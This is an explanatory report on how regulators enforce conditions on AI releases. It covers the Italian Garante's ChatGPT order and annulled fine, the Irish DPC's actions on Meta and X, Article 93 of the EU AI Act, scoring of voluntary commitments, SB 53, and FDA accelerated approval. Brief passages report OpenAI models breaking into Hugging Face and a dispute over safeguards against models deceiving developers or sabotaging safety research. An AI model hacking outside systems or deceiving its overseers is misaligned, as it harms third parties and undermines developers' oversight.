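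| Submit a plan for verifying ages, then put it into effect | 31 May for the plan; 30 September to start | Sent a list of options in May; chose a supplier in September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian mass media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest as its legal ground for using personal data, and reserved the right to examine the choice later. Under the GDPR, legitimate interest lets a company use such data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons.

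The Garante would suspend its March order as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven measures, so OpenAI could breach the last two only after ChatGPT had returned. All nine were orders under the GDPR, binding whether or not OpenAI agreed to them, and the maximum fine for breaching them was €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. If OpenAI carried out the measures badly, the Garante also reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary. This looks much like the American reservation clause of June 2026, except that the Garante attached it to published terms with dates, and OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the decision in court.

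On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven measures, and the Garante publicly explained the same day why the service could return. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante relied on a note from the company describing its changes. Anyone who opened the site could check much of that note, because the privacy notice, opt-out form and age gate were visible there.

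The settlement was looser than the April text in at least one respect. The Garante had asked for an age gate that would exclude minors, and its press release (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023) said that new users would have to declare they were over 18. OpenAI's gate let in teenagers who claimed to have a parent's permission. The Garante accepted this, and in 2024 it counted the gate in the company's favour when it calculated the fine.

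### The two measures due after ChatGPT's return

Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that age verification and the information campaign were still outstanding when the service reopened.

OpenAI met the formal deadlines on age verification. In a note of 31 May, it suggested several methods, including credit card checks and Italy's public digital identity system, and pointed out that European regulators had no common position. The Garante replied that choosing a method was the company's job. On 29 September, one day before the system had to be running, OpenAI said it would use the British firm Yoti, which could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie. A week later the Garante asked for more information about the system. The later fine concerned the lack of any age check before the March order, and did not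 penalise OpenAI over this measure.

The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's information campaign. On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had met the requirement. *La Repubblica* had interviewed OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and both *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* had carried notices in that day's print editions. OpenAI had also put up a web page and prepared a video that it hoped to publish with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered to run messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante said the plans fell below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

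OpenAI argued that it had little more than a month, few staff and no experience of such campaigns, or at worst had misread the order. This argument has some merit, because a national media campaign is harder to arrange than a web form and needed the regulator's cooperation. But OpenAI had met every condition for ChatGPT's return within 17 days, and missed one that fell due after the service was back. The Garante imposed a penalty nearly eighteen months later but did not restore the restriction.

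### The fine and its annulment

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover. It divided the sum into three parts:

- €9 million for failing to identify a legal basis for training before it began, poor transparency and the lack of age checks.
- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- €5.68 million for the information campaign.

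More than a third of the fine was therefore for breaching a single release condition. The Garante rated that breach as serious because ChatGPT's return had depended on the order. It also ordered a new campaign, this time lasting six months, whose plan and content it would approve in advance.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost its power to decide the case. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have transferred the case to the DPC at once.

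The Garante had argued that it kept control of violations already complete by then, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision.

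The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. That question now falls, in principle, to the DPC, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). When the court ruled, the Garante could still appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision.

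The same commentary argues that the Italian intervention worked anyway, since it forced changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The timing supports this for the notices, opt-outs and age gate, which OpenAI introduced within weeks of the order. The commentary also suggests that regulatory pressure helped persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe, but this claim is weaker. OpenAI told the court that it had incorporated its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante acted. This date also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI created the company to escape the Italian fine.

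### Meta's year-long pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It intended to start on 26 June, according to Silicon Republic. The DPC raised concerns, the privacy group noyb filed complaints, and on 14 June Meta agreed to pause.

The DPC used no formal power to obtain this. Its statement that day, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomed a "decision by Meta" that followed "intensive engagement". Meta said it was "disappointed by the request", according to Irish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*. OpenAI and the White House described the GPT-5.6 preview similarly two years later. But the DPC had a statute behind its request, and could have opened an inquiry or gone to court if Meta had refused.

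The DPC had questioned only the use of data for training. CAIDP's *Meta Pauses Launch of AI Models in Europe Amid Privacy Concerns* reports that Meta also put off launching its AI products in Europe. Its assistant, Meta AI, launched in the EU in March 2025, before Meta began training on Europeans' posts.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models, partly so that authorities across Europe would apply the same criteria. The Board issued the opinion in December. Meta then revised its plan, the DPC consulted the other authorities and made recommendations, and Meta set a new start date of 27 May 2025, eleven months after the original one.

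The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) describes what Meta changed in the meantime. Meta notified all users in 2024 and 2025 and gave them longer to respond. It made the objection form easier to use, put it inside the apps and kept it open for more than a year. It also told users how to make old posts private, which keeps them out of the training data. Meta removed identifying details from the training data, filtered the data sets and the model's answers, and updated its legal and risk assessments.

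Anyone with an account could check the notices and the form. The public depends on the DPC to check the filtering and the removal of identifying details, and the DPC depends largely on Meta's documents. The DPC therefore required Meta to submit a report in October 2025 evaluating how well its safeguards were working. This condition is sensible because it extends beyond the start of training, when Meta had the most incentive to cooperate. But Meta was to assess itself, and the DPC did not commit to publishing the result.

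Objecting early also matters more here than with most uses of data, because a company can delete a post from a database but cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from it. The year's delay gave people time to object before training, which was probably the most valuable thing the DPC obtained.

### X's undertaking to the Irish High Court

X, formerly Twitter, did not pause when Meta did. Between 7 May and 1 August 2024 it allegedly used European users' public posts to train Grok, the AI model it offers on its platform. On 8 August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for urgent relief under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. The DPC had never used that section before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024).

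X agreed the same day to suspend the training. It gave the court an undertaking that at first lasted only until the case returned in September, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the proceedings. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) identifies the data as posts by users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area from those twelve weeks. X must delete the posts and not process them for Grok, The Journal reported.

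An undertaking to a court differs from a promise in a letter mainly in how it can be enforced. If a company breaks a promise to an official, the official usually has to rely on other powers, which for Anthropic's commitments means bringing back a licence requirement of doubtful legality. An undertaking has the force of a court order. If X broke it, a judge could find the company in contempt and impose a fine, or in extreme cases order the seizure of assets or send responsible individuals to prison. The regulator would have to prove only that X had broken the undertaking, not that the training was unlawful. X would also get a hearing before an independent judge.

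The DPC got this result in four weeks. The result also suited X, because no court ruled that the training was illegal. The terms are easy to understand because they specify a set of posts, a start date, an end date and a duty to delete. However, outsiders cannot check whether X deleted the posts. The High Court does not monitor the company, so the DPC would have to discover a breach and bring it to the judge.

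The terms are precise, but they cover only twelve weeks of posts, and deleting stored posts does not by itself change a model that X has already trained on them. The Data Protection Commission (2024) welcomed the outcome. The undertaking ended the emergency but left open when a company may train on public posts at all. The DPC put that question to the European Data Protection Board the same month, in the request that also shaped Meta's revised plan. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had used Europeans' public posts lawfully to train Grok.

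### Article 93 of the AI Act

These authorities could act only because personal data was involved. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models themselves. It places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release such a model, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will.

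Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
- measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- limits on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall.

The last of these is closest to what the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, though the Commission would be using a power written for that purpose.

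Before making a request, the Commission may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It does not have to prove a violation first. Similarly, in EU merger control, companies offer commitments that the Commission attaches to its approval.

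Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. They do not expressly include breaking a commitment that the Commission has made binding, although the EU's antitrust rules do list this ground in their equivalent procedure. The Act mentions commitments in connection with fines only as a factor the Commission must consider when setting the amount. The Commission could probably treat a breach as an infringement of the Act, or formally request a measure and fine the provider for not complying. The penalty is still less clear than it should be, since the purpose of making commitments binding is to make them enforceable.

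The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including those in Articles 93 and 101, apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It would also widen the Commission's role in supervising applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The proposal would not change Article 93 or delay the August 2026 start of the enforcement powers, though the Parliament and the Council could still amend the proposal.

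By early December 2026, four months after the power took effect, there was no public sign that the Commission had requested a measure or made any provider's commitments binding. The Act does not require the Commission to announce a structured dialogue, so one could have been under way without the public knowing.

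## The voluntary AI agreements since 2023 and how far companies kept them

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make the commitments a company offers legally binding. Most of the promises AI developers have made to governments since 2023 have no such mechanism. A company that breaks one may lose goodwill with the US or UK government, but usually no agency can fine it for the broken promise itself.

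### What the companies promised

| Agreement | Companies | Promise about release | Leverage behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models with insiders and outsiders; report publicly on abilities, limits and safety tests | Publicity and the prospect of regulation |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, more later | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risks stay intolerable | Publicity and the next summit |
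| US testing agreements, August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Let government testers examine models before and after release | Mainly the value of government expertise |
| US testing agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | The same, including tests in classified settings | Probably also the expectation of a federal review |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight commitments of 2023, three of which bear directly on release. The companies agreed to try to make their models misbehave before release, known as red-teaming, and to bring in outsiders to do the same. They also agreed to share what they learned about dangerous abilities with governments and each other, and to publish reports on what each model could do and how they had tested it.

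The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they didn't apply to a model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. It never set up a way to monitor compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, which has mostly not happened in the United States. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody has cancelled the commitments.

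The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, went further on paper. Each company was to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Since each company chose its own level, it could keep the promise by choosing a high one. The original signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

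The testing agreements are narrower and easier to check, at least for the two parties. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced the first two in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The May 2026 agreements cover evaluation both before and after a model's public release, and officials from across government may take part.

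CAISI could not demand any of this, but a developer that signed got free testing by people with access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which it could not easily buy elsewhere. The three companies in the May 2026 agreements may have had another reason to sign, because they probably expected some kind of review either way. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials in April, and President Trump was due to sign his order on pre-release reviews sixteen days after CAISI announced the new agreements.

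### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to check the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

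The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. This weakness matters because companies cannot take back stolen weights. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, both because of their August 2024 testing agreements.

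Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and mostly got the points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

These scores cannot show how much the commitments changed company behavior. The early signatories may have scored better because they took the promises seriously, or because companies that already had such practices signed first. Wang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, but they took no measurements from before July 2023 that could test it.

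The paper also compares its results with a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*, whose reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and the article likewise found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public.

### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This limitation matters most for weight security, because describing defences in detail would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible.

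The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the best-known dispute over late safety documents. Google made the model available in late March 2025 but published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Critics said this broke its promises to report on new models. Google replied that the first version was experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Much of the disagreement was over what counts as a release. If a company can call a widely available model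 an experiment, it has a lot of room to decide when its promise begins to apply.

Evidence of what companies do in private is much rarer than evidence from published documents, and usually comes from leaks or journalists. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A review of published documents would not have detected this.

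### False statements as a route to enforcement

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable if the company misleads customers about keeping it. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements even when a company had no duty to say anything. If a developer falsely tells the public that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on that statement.

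FTC enforcement works best against specific claims, because the agency has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. One of the companies' promises to the White House was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is too vague to prove false. It would also be hard to argue that many people choose a chatbot because of how its maker protects the model's weights.

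The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order, often by agreement, and can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks it. The company then has an enforceable duty, similar to X's undertaking to the Irish High Court, but only after the FTC has investigated and either settled or won in court.

An FTC investigation can take years. Since 2023, the agency has been examining whether ChatGPT broke consumer protection law (Claims Journal, 2025). In the summer of 2026 it began a wider investigation, which became public at the end of September, when AI companies were facing criticism over security incidents they had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In mid-October the agency confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer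 protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to a source quoted by Axios, and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the agency also wants marketing materials. This suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early December there was no public sign that it had brought a case against either company.

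States have similar laws and have moved faster. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings.

Using deception law to hold companies to their safety statements has a perverse effect, because companies can lower their risk of being sued by saying less about safety. A law that requires them to publish their safety plans removes that option.

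### Laws that bind developers to their own plans

California and New York have both passed such a law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a year later. Both laws impose their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

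| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Due by the time of release | A report summarising the risk assessments and their results | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
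| Maximum penalty in an earlier version | $10 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

AGORA's database of AI policy documents includes the text of the Californian law as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the New York law, which also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to add reporting rules. Late changes to both texts lowered the penalties, according to California State Assembly analysts and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

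Neither state can refuse permission to release a model. But SB 53 does impose a release condition, because a large developer that launches a model in California without its risk summary breaks the law. Unlike the federal conditions of June 2026, this one is public. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That definition would have made it harder for Google to treat Gemini 2.5 Pro as unreleased.

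SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who report violations to the authorities, which may be its most useful provision because staff can see conduct that outsiders cannot.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes the plan it must follow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a plan to do almost nothing. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which makes the change public but does not prevent it. Companies may respond by writing vaguer plans, which are harder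 to break.

The penalties are also small. A developer covered by the main duties earns more than $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The EU's limit for general-purpose models is 3%. A state could seek a larger total by alleging many violations, but no court has yet decided how to count them.

### Alleged breaches in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this level required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

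OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the documents were unambiguous. Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote both the rule and the clarification that excused the company, and it published the clarification in the safety report for the same model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

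In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation is simpler to check than the first, because an outsider can settle most of it by looking for the documents.

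SB 53 was much less useful after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the incident fell outside the law. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not during a test designed to elicit deception. Legislators had narrowed the definition before passing the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls the omission a mistake, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

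The duty to follow a published framework applies even if no one was hurt, so the state might still enforce it over the same events. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims include deceptive safety statements and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026), which are much older legal ideas than SB 53, California's AI law. If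 the court accepts them, a state would not need an AI law to punish a developer for tests that go wrong. No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

### What the agreements built

The voluntary agreements look better when judged by what governments learned to do because of them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do without them. A company is unlikely to give such a version to testers it does not trust.

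Officials drew on this experience within weeks, when CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards and then GPT-5.6. An agency with no experience would have struggled to do either that quickly. Britain's record also improved. In April 2024 the UK institute was reportedly waiting for models from three of four developers, but by July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 before launch.

The agreements also gave legislators a practice to write into law. SB 53's opening findings say that publishing safety frameworks had already become an industry best practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough, so the law made it compulsory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*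 points to signs of an emerging consensus on published frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

It is less clear whether governments needed to begin with voluntary promises. A law passed in 2023 might have given testers access sooner, but it would also have fixed definitions when few officials had examined a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on similar grounds in *Trust but Verify*, as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They think California still needs a stronger system for assessing models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

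Governments can also easily set aside testing capacity that depends on consent. The executive order of June 2026 left CAISI only a small role in reviews. Governments still ask companies for promises, however. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies had started work on adopting the safety framework President Trump requested in September.

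## Accelerated drug approval: proof promised after sales begin

Under accelerated approval in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, on condition that it completes a further study, called a confirmatory trial. A statute backs the company's promise to do so, unlike most of the AI companies' voluntary commitments. The pathway dates from 1992, so there are more than thirty years of evidence on how companies and the regulator behave once sales have begun.

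### How the bargain works

The FDA created accelerated approval during the HIV/AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while drug makers ran the long trials that the law normally requires. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for a research institute that assesses the value of medicines, distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A clinical endpoint measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that doctors hope will predict the clinical endpoint.

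Some surrogates have a long record of predicting patients' health. Lower LDL cholesterol, for example, reliably predicts fewer heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA accepts it for regular approval. For accelerated approval, the agency accepts weaker surrogates if they are "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit.

The process has five steps:

1. The company applies with evidence from a surrogate or other early measure, for a serious condition with few good treatments.
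2. The FDA approves the drug and agrees a timetable for the confirmatory trial with the company.
3. The company sells the drug while it runs the trial.
4. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one.
5. If the trial fails, the FDA usually asks the company to give up the approval. If the company refuses, the agency can begin a formal withdrawal, which the company can contest.

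The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, called an indication, so a company can lose approval for one use and keep it for another. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial had failed to show that the drug helped these patients live longer. Zepzelca remains on sale as a maintenance treatment in combination with another medicine (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

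Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly, since it is already earning money and a bad result could end the sales. The trial also becomes harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a study that might assign them to the comparison group.

### How many trials ran late

In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, checked how many companies were behind schedule. The investigators looked up the trials for every accelerated approval the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to the end of 2021, using the agency's public database as of May 2022, and interviewed FDA staff. They also used insurance claims to estimate what public programmes had spent on the drugs with late trials.

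According to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 104 of 278 approvals still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with late trials.

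Most of the unfinished trials were therefore still within their original schedule. Companies do not cause every delay either. BioPharma Dive noted that common causes were changes in the standard treatment, which can make a trial's design obsolete, and the sale of the drug to a new owner. But Anjali Deshmukh and two colleagues, who studied the timing of trials for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021, wrote that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays" (HCPLive).

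The problem extends to other studies that the FDA requires after approval. The journalist David Hilzenrath analyzed the agency's data and found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) gives the example of Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases. In 2021 the FDA approved it over the objections of some of its experts and required a long safety study, partly to look for liver damage. By the autumn of 2025 the manufacturer had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval.

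Other recent research is more favourable to the companies. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (2026) reports that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them at approval. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a study finished years late still counts as completed. The figure also covers all kinds of follow-up study, many easier to run than a trial that must show whether patients live longer.

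### How many drugs turned out to work

Cancer drugs make up most accelerated approvals. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (*JAMA*, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff used FDA data to trace the 129 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. They counted a drug as beneficial only if its confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

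Of the 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, and 10 (22%) had been withdrawn. The other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a benefit to patients, so the FDA must have converted at least nine that had not.

The explanation lies in what the FDA accepts as confirmation. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 conversions from the eleven-year period:

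| Evidence for the regular approval | Number of cancer uses |
|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 19 |
| Patients lived longer before their cancer grew (progression-free survival) | 21 |
| Tumours shrank, with or without evidence on how long the effect lasted | 7 |
| None, since the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

In more than half the cases, the FDA based its confirmation on a different surrogate from the one used for the original approval, or on the same surrogate measured for longer. The confirming trial often studied different patients too, and in 30 of the 48 cases the regular approval covered a different use from the original one, such as treatment at an earlier stage of the disease.

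The 43% figure probably understates how many of the drugs help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which narrows the difference in survival. Some trials are also too small to detect a difference. However, an ambiguous result is not the proof the company promised, whatever the reason for it.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers a longer period and finds a similar pattern. It followed 166 cancer uses given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to full approval, 18% had been withdrawn and 20% were unresolved. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal, but a quarter of the withdrawn uses had kept their approval for nearly eight years or longer.

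Bad drugs do leave the market sooner than they used to. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a cancer research association's account of the *JAMA* study, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. An analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite shows a similar drop, from 9.5 to 3.2 years. For successful drugs, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years in the first analysis but fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years in the second. The second analysis includes approvals up to 2024, and any recent ones that had already converted must have done so quickly, which may explain much of the difference.

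### Makena

In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. A small study suggested that it made another premature birth less likely, and the agency took this as a sign that babies would be healthier. It required a larger trial to check whether they were.

That trial reported in 2019 and found no benefit. The drug nevertheless stayed on sale for another four years:

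- In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval. The manufacturer asked for a hearing.
- In October 2022 the hearing took place. The drug centre, the manufacturer Covis Pharma and members of the public spoke, and an advisory committee voted.
- By 6 March 2023 both sides could file written arguments about the presiding officer's report (FDA).
- Later that month Covis announced that it was withdrawing the drug voluntarily, as Contemporary Pediatrics reported.
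- On 6 April 2023 the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions, with immediate effect.

The process took two and a half years from proposal to decision. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, quotes the commissioner, Robert Califf, calling it "tragic" that researchers had found no effective way to prevent premature birth. The lack of an alternative helps explain why doctors and patients were reluctant to lose the drug. But Makena could cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, and FDA staff had concluded that there was no reason to accept those risks without a proven benefit.

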